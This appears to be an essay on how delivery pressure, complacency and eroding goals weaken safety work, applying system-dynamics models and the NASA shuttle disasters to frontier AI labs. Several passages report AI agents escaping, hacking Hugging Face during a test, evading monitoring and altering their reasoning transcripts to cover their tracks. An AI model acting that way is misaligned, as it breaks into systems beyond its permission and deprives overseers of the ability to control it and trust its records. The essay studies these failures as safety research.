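The model's central equation shows how testing can look like a waste of time:

features released = staff × output per person × (1 − error rate × share of errors that tests catch)

Rahmandad illustrates this with an error rate of 40 per cent and tests that catch 90 per cent of errors. A team that attempts 100 features gets 40 wrong, catches 36 of those and releases 64 features, four of them flawed. If it cuts testing until it catches only half its errors, it releases 80 features, 20 of them flawed. The release rate rises by a quarter, and five times as many flaws reach customers. Rahmandad notes that less testing would look better in a model that stops at the release date. A manager whose bonus depends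 on release dates also has an incentive to test less.

In one simulation, a team that normally received six new feature requests a month received ten a month for four months. It worked faster and recovered. When requests temporarily rose to 13 a month instead, the team never recovered, even after they returned to six, because hurried work created more rework, which made the team hurry more.

Rahmandad built this model from interviews about Alpha and Beta, so its ability to reproduce their histories isn't independent evidence that it is right. Alpha had also been through several mergers and acquisitions, which could damage a product even without overwork.

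### When a backlog starts to grow by itself

The simulated team passed a tipping point somewhere between 10 and 13 requests a month. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) explain how a backlog can push people past such a point in an emergency. They start with the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A bomb at another airport had diverted both planes. One crew then had to cope with a runway too narrow for normal manoeuvres, garbled radio messages, drifting cloud and a legal limit on its working hours. Pilots know how to deal with each of these problems, but this crew faced them all at once.

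In the model, pending interruptions are a stock, which arrivals fill and resolutions drain. The size of this backlog determines how much stress people are under:

stress = (pending ÷ time allowed to clear them) ÷ normal rate of work

A little stress makes people work faster, but too much makes them lose track and make bad decisions, and any interruption they handle wrongly stays in the backlog. In the simulations, people normally resolved ten interruptions a minute. They caught up after a one-minute rise of 100 per cent in arrivals, but after a one-minute rise of 120 per cent, the backlog grew until the system collapsed.

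A made-up safety team shows the arithmetic. It receives 100 alerts a week, normally resolves 100, and tries to clear its whole backlog each week, so a backlog of 100 means a stress of 1. Assume that

alerts resolved in a week = 100 × stress × (4 − stress) ÷ 3

and that the team resolves nothing once stress passes 4, which exaggerates what real people do. It resolves 100 alerts at a stress of 1, 133 at a stress of 2, and only 100 again at a stress of 3. One bad week then adds either 180 or 220 alerts to the usual backlog of 100.

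| Week | Backlog after 180 extra | Resolved | Backlog after 220 extra | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 112 | 320 | 85 |
| 2 | 268 | 118 | 335 | 73 |
| 3 | 250 | 125 | 362 | 46 |
| 4 | 225 | 131 | 416 | 0 |
| 5 | 194 | 133 | 516 | 0 |

A difference of 40 alerts determines whether the team recovers or stops functioning. The tipping point is a backlog of 300, above which the team resolves fewer alerts than arrive. If the lab stopped all new alerts throughout week 2, perhaps by pausing the work that generates them, the larger backlog would fall to 262 and the team could recover by itself. The same pause in week 3 would leave a backlog of 316, still above the tipping point.

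A heavier routine workload reduces the burst of alerts that the team can absorb. If 120 alerts arrived in an ordinary week, the normal backlog would be about 137 and the tipping point about 263, so the largest burst the team could absorb would fall from 200 alerts to about 126. At 133 alerts a week, it could not absorb any burst. A safety team needs spare capacity for bad months, but a manager looking for savings is likely to consider only the quiet months, when the team looks underused.

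Rudolph and Repenning conclude that people near the tipping point are in no state to rethink their rules, so they should follow rules they made earlier, when they could think clearly. Climbers on Everest set a time at which everyone must turn back, however close the summit is. A lab could similarly decide what would justify delaying a release before it sets the release date.

The assumption that moderate stress helps and heavy stress harms comes from a 1908 experiment that gave electric shocks to mice in a maze. Psychologists disagree about how widely it applies. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for emergencies lasting minutes or hours, but accept that studies of strain over weeks or months often fail to find the pattern. The model therefore suits the hours after an AI agent escapes better than the months before a launch, and the weekly table above applies it over a longer period than they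 defend. The model also assumes that people can't ignore pending problems. A safety team can ignore alerts, which relieves its stress but adds the underlying problems to the lab's unresolved weaknesses.

### Testing time, late documents and computing power

If frontier labs are in a capability trap, we would expect their testing periods to get shorter, their safety documents to come out late, and their staff to spend more time on urgent repairs. There is some evidence for each of these, though most of it could have another explanation.

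The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to evaluate new models from months to days. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods partly to automated tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. The delay may mean only that Google wrote the document late, after testing on time. The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk assessments for OpenAI's Astra models is more serious, if accurate. Outsiders seem to have no consistent data for 2026 on how many days each model was tested.

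*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a September briefing by Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI. Chan said that the models labs use internally "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought that too little red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might have contributed to recent incidents, though he didn't name any.

Labs sometimes leave safeguards off on purpose rather than for lack of time. OpenAI said it did so during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A lab might do this to measure a model's full capabilities, and a longer schedule wouldn't have changed that choice. But OpenAI's report also showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, and more time spent on monitoring might have helped.

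The clearest sign that neglected prevention causes problems later is that OpenAI paused training in August 2026 and again in September after another escape. The pauses resemble Alpha's urgent repairs if more prevention would have found the weaknesses beforehand, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have. Delivery pressure evidently doesn't always prevail. OpenAI dropped plans to release its newest model after its own researchers raised concerns, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter summarising press reports.

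These pauses also matter to the theory because they show that neglect can slow a lab down. A refinery that neglects its pumps produces less fuel, and its managers notice. An AI lab with poor safeguards can keep releasing models at full speed, because much of the harm falls on other people. In that case neglect doesn't lower the lab's output or add to the pressure, so the lab isn't in a capability trap, although the people it harms may be no better off. The loop closes only when neglected weaknesses take up the lab's time through investigations, emergency fixes or a halt to training, as they began to do in 2026.

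In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of a fixed amount. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would be only 2 per cent of the new total. Outsiders seem to have no comparable figure for OpenAI or its rivals in 2025 or 2026, and no reliable count of safety staff as a share of each company, so they can't tell whether these shares have risen or fallen since 2024.

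Even a constant share might not be enough, because tests become less informative as models improve. A safety team could run as many tests as last year and still know less about the newest model than it did about earlier ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how well testers can track the danger of new systems. In their model, when investment in new tests falls behind, testers underestimate the danger or notice too late that a system has crossed a threshold. The paper treats competition between labs as one cause of this lag. In Repenning and Sterman's terms, a set of tests is part of a lab's capability, and rapid progress in AI makes it erode faster.

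### The people who leave

Several safety researchers have complained about their labs' priorities when they left. Jan Leike, who co-led the team that was promised the computing power, wrote in May 2024 that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

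David Robinson's complaint comes closest to describing a capability trap, and it resembles how BP's refinery workers felt about the butane. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in October 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson also said that staff were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a retelling of the essay by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

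Robinson also objected to the company's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants labs to run more like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

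Robinson blames OpenAI's culture, but Repenning and Sterman would probably look first at its deadlines. They argue that pressure partly shapes culture, because a company that relies on last-minute rescues promotes the people who carry them out. If they are right, asking staff to care more will achieve little while the launch schedule stays the same.

Resignations are weak statistical evidence because people who are content with their employer's safety work rarely write essays about it. Without knowing how many safety staff each lab has, we also can't tell whether safety staff leave more often than other employees. Of these complaints, only Leike's and Robinson's are directly about product work displacing prevention, while Coxon's and Adler's concerns were broader. Still, Leike and Robinson were well placed to know how OpenAI divided its time, and they made similar complaints more than two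 years apart.

Departures can also make the problem worse, because much of a lab's capability depends on what its employees know. Repenning and Sterman observe that improvements fade sooner in organisations where products and people change quickly, as they do at every frontier lab. After three and a half years, Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of preventing plane crashes or reactor meltdowns.

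### Whether AI tools free up the time

All of this assumes that prevention takes about as many human hours as it used to. AI tools may be changing that, in which case a lab could shorten its testing period and still test more than before. Ten days of automated testing might cover more than a small team could in three months. The Financial Times's figures therefore show that OpenAI spent less calendar time on testing, but not that it tested less.

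*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For monitoring training runs, the success rate was 79 per cent. That would be a great help to an overstretched team, although watching a training run for technical faults is easier than watching a model that may be trying to avoid detection.

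Investigators of the Hugging Face hack used AI tools to review the agents' records, but Chan called the tools "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. If a tool misses such deception, people may end up more confident than they were without it, whereas missing a crashed training run wastes money.

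Automation can also fail to speed up the slowest human step. During one escape, somebody stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours after OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, according to 华尔街见闻's account of Robinson's essay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a newer system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but a person or an automated system still has to give that order.

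The same tools also give people more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the trap, in which working faster necessarily lowers quality.

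If the share of bad changes stays steady while the number of changes doubles, the number of bad changes doubles too. Counting reversals also misses any mistakes that nobody noticed. In Rahmandad's model, the flaws that cause a team to fail surface months later, after managers have decided that the new pace is working.

AI tools reduce the hours staff spend on review only if they speed up review more than production. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week and a person spends half an hour reviewing each, which takes 50 hours. If AI doubles the number of changes, review takes 100 hours. If AI also halves the time per review, the total returns to 50 hours and no time is saved. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to speed up production and a weaker one to speed up review.

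How managers use the time they save may matter more than the tools that save it. Repenning and Sterman found that many improvement programmes stalled after early success because executives responded to the gains by cutting jobs or raising targets. In the programmes that lasted, leaders deliberately put the freed time back into improvement. If automation saves a lab's testers a month, executives can use it for deeper tests or an earlier release. OpenAI's testing periods were getting shorter in 2025, which suggests that at least some of the saved time went to earlier releases.

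## How uneventful periods lower the safety standard

Delivery pressure can make a team miss its safety standard. If nothing bad follows, managers may lower the standard to match what the team achieves. This change is hard to reverse, because people who think safety has slipped can no longer show that the team is missing an agreed standard.

### The boundary nobody can see

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictures an organisation moving inside a space with three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they will accept; and if it crosses the third, its work is no longer safe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures move the organisation towards the safety boundary.

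People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. This variation has no particular direction by itself, but two steady pressures turn it into a drift.

Managers can see from the accounts when money is running out, and people can tell when they are exhausted. They get much less warning when they approach the limit of safe operation, because designers of dangerous systems build in several layers of defence. When one layer lapses, the others usually hold, and nobody sees any effect.

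Suppose a lab faces 50 dangerous attempts to misuse its model each year and has three independent safeguards, each of which stops 90 per cent of the attempts that reach it. About one attempt in a thousand gets past all three, so the lab can expect one failure every 20 years. If one team lets its safeguard lapse, the lab can expect a failure every two years, but there is still a 60 per cent chance that the first year passes without one. If a second team then lets its safeguard lapse too, believing that the other two are still in place, the lab can expect five failures a year. Either team's decision might have been tolerable if the other had kept its safeguard. This illustrates Rasmussen's point that the location of the safety boundary for one group depends on what other groups have already given up.

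Broken rules are a poor guide to how far an organisation has drifted. Rasmussen observes that people almost never follow written instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by following them exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule. Rasmussen instead reads the court reports on Bhopal, Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the British chemical plant at Flixborough as records of whole organisations moving towards an accident under pressure to cut costs.

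A safety campaign can counter the drift toward lower safety standards only while someone sustains it. Rasmussen is more hopeful about locating the boundary of safe operation and making it visible to the people near it. That is difficult for a frontier lab because each more capable model can move the boundary.

Rasmussen's account helps interpret accidents, but it offers no general measure of how close an organisation is to the edge of safe operation. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later conference paper, turns the account into a system dynamics model, and its simulations reproduce the drift towards that edge. So the pressures Rasmussen describes are enough to cause drift in principle, but the simulations don't show how strong those pressures are in a real lab.

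### Complacency and eroding goals

Two feedback loops describe the drift in more detail. Marais and Leveson included both in their early set of safety archetypes. Marais developed the set in a thesis and in *Archetypes for organizational safety* (2006), a journal article with Leveson and Joseph Saleh.

The complacency loop begins when close oversight by managers and regulators makes accidents rare in an organisation that used to have too many. People stop believing that an accident could happen. Inspections and training start to look like an expensive nuisance, and people who need to balance a budget can argue for cutting them. The cuts raise the risk, but accidents don't follow at once, so the lower level of oversight seems about right. Marais adds that repairs made after an accident can add to the complacency, because people feel safer once they know somebody has fixed the problem.

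Suppose the chance of a serious incident starts at 2 per cent a quarter, managers cut oversight by a tenth after every quiet quarter, and halving oversight doubles the chance of an incident. By the twelfth quarter, oversight has fallen to 31 per cent of its original level and the chance of an incident has more than tripled, to 6.4 per cent. Yet managers who make these cuts still have a 63 per cent chance of getting through all three years without a serious incident, compared with 78 per cent if they cut nothing.

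Marais and Leveson propose setting oversight by the level of risk rather than by the recent accident record. This requires another way to measure risk. Marais suggests investigating smaller and smaller events as the larger ones become rare, which also keeps investigators in practice. A lab that no longer had breakouts could start investigating every attempt its sandbox blocked.

In the eroding-goals loop, an organisation that falls short of its own standard can either improve, which is slow, or lower the standard, which closes the gap immediately. Marais and Leveson note that people may not regard lowering the standard as a failure, and that each lowering makes the next one easier.

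Imagine a lab whose standard is 100 hours of adversarial testing before each release. Its staff always manage 90 per cent of whatever the standard is, and each quarter the managers move the standard a quarter of the way towards what the staff achieved:

new standard = old standard − ¼ × (old standard − hours achieved)

With a shortfall of 10 per cent, the standard falls by 2.5 per cent a quarter.

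| | Standard (hours) | Achieved (hours) | Share of standard achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| After 1 year | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| After 2 years | 82 | 73 | 90% |
| After 3 years | 74 | 66 | 90% |

In three years the standard falls by 26 per cent, and the staff do 66 hours of testing where the lab once required 100. Every report to the board would still show the lab meeting 90 per cent of its standard, so only somebody who had kept the original document would see the decline.

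The same rule can also raise a standard. If staff beat it by 10 per cent every quarter, it would rise by 34 per cent in three years. Adjusting a standard to experience is therefore not a mistake in itself, and the result depends on whether the lab usually falls short. Marais and Leveson recommend tying the standard to something outside the organisation, such as a regulator's minimum, so that any change is visible and difficult to make. They also warn about a form of erosion in which managers keep the standard but repeatedly postpone the deadline for meeting it.

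### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's space shuttle provides an unusually full record of both loops, because official investigators examined the agency after two fatal accidents 17 years apart.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Engineers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, but the ring still sealed the joint. Engineers blamed the putty around it and concluded that the design could tolerate the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), that first decision was the turning point. From then on, engineers took further damage as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted.

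NASA declared the shuttle fully operational after four flights. In December 1982 it moved the solid rocket booster joint into its most serious risk category, for parts that had no dependable backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. It later moved the joint back down a level, and in the month before Challenger's last launch it marked the joint problem as closed in its reporting system.

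Engineers had a strong warning in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after three nights of record cold on the pad and gas burned past the first O-ring to the second. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but the work had low priority because the official rating did not make it urgent and such cold seemed unlikely to return. The cold returned a year later, and on 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning. They had no test results to prove their case, and NASA was by then asking its contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe, when it should have been asking for proof that it was safe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

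The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president, called NASA's safety programme silent. It recommended a new safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that NASA had created the office without that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. In Marais and Leveson's terms, the goal had eroded but appeared to have been achieved. NASA presented the reorganisation as one of its most significant improvements since the Challenger accident.

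The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. Over the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power, and NASA handed contractors more of the work, including some of the safety oversight. In September 2001 a senior official testified that the shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five.

Throughout those years, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle, which the design did not account for either. One type of large piece came off on about a tenth of the flights for which there is visible evidence. Because NASA had always budgeted for replacing damaged heat-shield tiles, its staff treated foam strikes as a maintenance cost. They classed them as "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA had introduced that label after Challenger to direct more attention to unfamiliar problems, which left less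 for familiar ones.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the event a lower status than earlier ones. They made corrective action due after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. In January 2003 foam hit Columbia about 82 seconds into that flight, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven. The investigators concluded that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about departures from the design had all returned.

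NASA still stopped flying, sometimes for months, when engineers found faulty wiring or cracked metal parts that could obviously destroy a shuttle. Its standards slipped for problems that kept recurring while shuttles returned safely.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the lead-up to the Columbia accident as a set of feedback loops. Each successful increase in the launch rate raised expectations for the next. Fixing problems made people more complacent, and safety work delayed launches, which gave managers another reason to do less of it. NASA also issued waivers, which allowed shuttles to fly with a potential problem not fully resolved. The paper reports that more than 3,000 were in force at any time, in a system with just over 4,000 critical components. If most critical components have a waiver, people are unlikely to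 see another one as a warning.

NASA's history can't show how much of the decline was due to complacency, because the agency had quiet years and budget pressure at the same time. Marais and Leveson's loop includes both. A programme that loses 40 per cent of its purchasing power would probably have weaker safety work even if everyone in it stayed afraid of an accident.

### What Vaughan's theory adds

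The loops explain why managers might want a lower standard, but not why capable engineers who followed the rules and knew that lives were at stake came to agree with it. In a 1996 book about the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed this to what she called the normalization of deviance. People accept a departure from a safety rule, no disaster follows, and after enough repetitions they no longer see it as a departure.

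Vaughan argued against a simpler explanation, that managers know the danger, weigh it against the schedule and gamble. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the shuttle launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia investigators, who adopted Vaughan's theory, replied that a person playing Russian roulette knows the gun may be loaded. NASA's staff judged one launch at a time, and after each formal review they believed it was safe to fly.

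The remedy depends on which of these explanations applies. Harsher penalties might deter a manager who is knowingly taking a risk, but they would have little effect on one who sincerely believes the evidence. That manager needs somebody outside the group to ask what the original rule was and why the group stopped applying it.

Marais rejects much of Vaughan's theory, pointing out that the damage on the 1981 flight changed the evidence about the O-rings' risk, not the risk itself. Engineers routinely see parts behave differently from the plan, and they can't treat every case as an alarm. The damage on that flight also turned out to be the worst found on a main O-ring in that type of joint on any booster NASA recovered, which is hard to reconcile with an account in which engineers accepted steadily worse damage.

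Marais has a different explanation for why the problem lasted. Engineers needed evidence that the problem was serious to get money and time for a proper investigation, but they could not get that evidence without the investigation.

This is a real addition because it shows how a standard can slip even when some people remain worried. But Marais's main objection, that nobody at NASA knowingly accepted more risk, does little to weaken Vaughan's account, because Vaughan also thinks they acted in good faith. Vaughan argues that people changed how they interpreted the damage, which can happen while the physical risk stays constant.

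### Three disasters and the AI labs

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's theory to frontier labs. They examine the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms in these cases: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps bad news from the people who could act on it, and overseers who lose their independence.

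At Three Mile Island, operators had grown used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them. When a valve stuck open, they faced a combination of faults that their training hadn't covered. At Boeing, engineers gave a flight-control program more and more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. At each step, someone judged the change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee.

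Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate together in AI: labs compete intensely, treat an uneventful release as support for the next one, separate safety staff from product staff, and write and enforce their own safety frameworks. The comparison on safety frameworks is the most persuasive because it rests on public documents. The claim that anyone urging caution at a lab now carries the burden of proof, as at NASA, would need evidence of how labs make release decisions internally, and the paper has little.

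The choice of cases is a larger problem. All three are famous failures, chosen because investigators documented them well. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. To find that out, a researcher would also need to study organisations that drifted and never had an accident, which few people investigate.

Suppose 90 per cent of large technical organisations, including the safe ones, show the four mechanisms. Then a researcher who picked three disasters would find the mechanisms in all three 73 per cent of the time, even if the mechanisms played no part in causing accidents. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found normalization in every industry examined, from oil to healthcare. This suggests the pattern is common, but the more common it is, the less it helps to predict which organisation will fail.

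The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. It is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault at all, whereas an engineer can measure the damage to an O-ring. People at AI labs also know far more about this kind of failure than people at NASA or Boeing did, although according to the paper that awareness is probably not enough. The departures of safety staff and the revisions to safety policies could be signs of either drift or learning.

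Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether labs are learning or normalizing deviance. If labs are learning, their policy revisions should follow new information about safety, and their thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, and the policy language should become more permissive. The paper leaves this test for future work, but enough revisions are public to begin testing.

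### How labs have rewritten their frameworks

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No provision for lowering safeguards because of a rival | May lower them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security had to withstand a wider range of insiders | Excludes insiders with access to systems that handle a model's weights |
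| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | Adds one, and extends safety reviews to some large internal deployments |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Stop training more capable models if safeguards are not ready | Delay only under narrower conditions, but publish regular risk reports |

OpenAI can use its clause only if it confirms that the rival's release has changed the risk, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. Anthropic had put a similar provision in a footnote to its policy in October 2024.

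The obvious objection is that if every lab has such a clause, the least careful one can set off a round of reductions. Every other lab could stay a little safer than that one and still become less safe than before. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also complained that the company had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had not listed this among the changes. In a 2025 paper, Coggins and colleagues argued that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation. However, the same revision added a requirement for written reports on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

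Anthropic changed more in its February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it is leading the AI race and its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant.

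Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping unilaterally would not have helped anyone while competitors continued. The company also said that governments had been slow to act, that the science of measuring these risks was immature, and that a single company could hardly meet some of the strictest requirements by itself. Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried that, without a fixed point at which development must stop, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

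There is a good argument on Anthropic's side, since a promise that a company would break under pressure offers little protection, and regular reports give outsiders something to check. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 shows that this checking can be serious. But the old promise was meant to oblige the company to stop, and a report can describe a growing danger without doing that.

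Of the four revisions, Anthropic's change of May 2025 looks most like an eroding goal. The company narrowed its security standard about a week before announcing that it had applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a lab shouldn't weaken a standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic's security probably still improved, because the company was adding protections that month and applied the stricter level as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed it.

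The revisions give mixed results on Barkett and colleagues' test. Google DeepMind's revision fits learning, as do OpenAI's rules of November 2026, which followed escapes by its own models. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 and Anthropic's revision of February 2026 both refer to competitors, which fits the other prediction. But timing will be weak evidence in an industry this busy. If rivals released a major model once a month, and a researcher counted every revision in the two weeks after a release as a response to it, nearly half of all revisions would be counted by chance. The researcher would also have to decide whether replacing a promise to pause with a series of public reports makes a policy looser or stricter overall.

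OpenAI and Anthropic both justified their looser terms by pointing to rivals rather than to a good safety record, so these changes are weak evidence for the complacency loop and better evidence that outside pressure lowers goals. Anthropic also announced and explained its change, whereas the NASA engineers Vaughan described didn't notice that their standard was moving. Quiet years may still have contributed indirectly, because Anthropic gave the lack of regulation as one of its reasons, and a disaster might have brought that regulation.

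Marais and Leveson would want something outside the company to keep its safety standard from falling. California's SB 53 partly does this by requiring a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law leaves most of the standard's content to the company, and a cut of 2.5 per cent in any single quarter might not seem material.

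## How serious incidents raise safety effort, and how the effect fades

A serious accident can raise a safety standard much faster than quiet years lower it. NASA grounded the space shuttle for more than two years after both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, but the second accident also showed how much NASA had forgotten of what it learned from the first. Organisational researchers call this a cycle of learning and forgetting. OpenAI and Anthropic went through the learning phase in 2026, and it is too early to know whether they will forget what they learned.

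### A model of learning and forgetting

Liu and Triantis (2024) model the cycle using system dynamics in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. A serious error draws managers' attention to safety. That attention slowly builds safety knowledge, which makes another error less likely. With fewer errors, attention fades and then knowledge declines, until errors become likely again.

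Attention, A, is a stock that changes each month like this:

change in A = E × (G − A) ÷ Tg − A ÷ Te

E is 1 when a serious error happens and 0 otherwise. G is the level of attention managers want after an error, Tg is the time attention takes to grow, and Te is the time it takes to erode. Liu and Triantis also divide Tg by 16, a technical fix that makes attention rise faster. The gain in attention depends on the gap between G and A, so a second error soon after the first adds less because people are already alert.

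Attention determines how strongly the organisation focuses on safety, S, on a scale from 0 to 1:

S = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(A − N)))

Here N is the normal level of attention and α is how sharply the organisation reacts to a departure from it. Safety knowledge, K, is the second stock, and it moves towards S:

change in K = (S − K) ÷ time to learn, when S is above K

change in K = (S − K) ÷ time to forget, when S is below K

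Finally, knowledge determines the chance of a serious error, P:

P = γ × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−p(K − χ))))

The chance of a serious error can't exceed γ, and it is half of γ when knowledge equals the threshold χ. If γ is 10 per cent, χ is 0.5 and p is 10, the chance is 9.5 per cent for an organisation with knowledge of 0.2 and 0.5 per cent for one with knowledge of 0.8. Liu and Triantis call p pressure from managers, but in the equation it only makes the curve steeper. More pressure would reduce errors in an organisation with knowledge above χ, which is hard to believe given the case of Du Pont's pumps.

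When no new errors happen, the only term left in the attention equation is A ÷ Te, so attention shrinks by the same proportion every month:

attention left after t months = attention at the start × e^(−t ÷ Te)

If Te is 12 months, half of the added attention is gone in a little over eight months, and 37 per cent remains after one year, 14 per cent after two and 5 per cent after three. Twelve months is only an illustration, and the true figure for a frontier lab could be much shorter or longer.

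Knowledge follows a different pattern because it lags behind attention. The table below uses a simplified version of the model, in which the level of knowledge moves directly towards the level of attention. Learning takes 12 months, forgetting takes 24, and one serious error raises attention from 0 to 100.

| Months after the error | Attention | Safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 61 | 30 |
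| 12 | 37 | 37 |
| 24 | 14 | 31 |
| 36 | 5 | 22 |
| 48 | 2 | 15 |

Knowledge peaks a year after the error, when attention has already fallen by almost two-thirds. A manager who reviews safety spending then will find the organisation safer than at any time since the error, and will probably conclude that it can spend less. That conclusion will look right for the next year, because knowledge falls by only about a sixth in that time.

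Liu and Triantis's simulations show the same delay. They run their model for 100 months with a serious error at month 20. Attention jumps at once and then fades, while knowledge keeps rising after attention peaks and declines only later. In another version, attention responds to the chance of an error rather than to an actual one. The organisation then swings between alertness and neglect, but the swings shrink over time, and it ends with slightly more knowledge than it had at the start. Liu and Triantis expect that in real life new shocks would keep the swings going.

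They also compare a company that puts safety first with one that puts profit first. The profit-focused company has more errors, so it gets more practice at dealing with them and ends up with more safety knowledge. A lab's long list of lessons from past incidents therefore isn't evidence that it is safer than a rival with a short list.

Liu and Triantis built the model from other researchers' findings rather than fitting it to data, and their one-to-ten scale for the severity of errors does not correspond to any real measurement. They use the same symbol for two different delays, the time to learn and the time attention takes to erode. They also treat every serious error as equally new, though they suspect that people pay more attention to unfamiliar kinds. The model shows that its assumptions are enough to produce a cycle, but estimating how quickly a real organisation forgets requires other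 evidence.

### Drug companies and rocket launches

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015, *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*) looked for a cycle of rising and fading attention to safety in the drug industry, where a serious error can be very expensive (Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over its painkiller Vioxx). They measured safety by companies' serious errors and innovation by their patents. After a serious error, companies focused more on safety and less on innovation, but their focus shifted back as time passed.

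A drug company can fail by selling a drug that turns out to be dangerous or by holding back one that would have been safe and useful. People worry about the first failure after a disaster and the second after a long quiet period. A return to innovation is therefore not always a lapse, since a company that stopped developing drugs after one bad one would also harm patients. Patents are also a limited measure of a company's attention, because a company facing billions of dollars in claims may cut research when it is short of money, and the patent record would look the same as if its attention had shifted.

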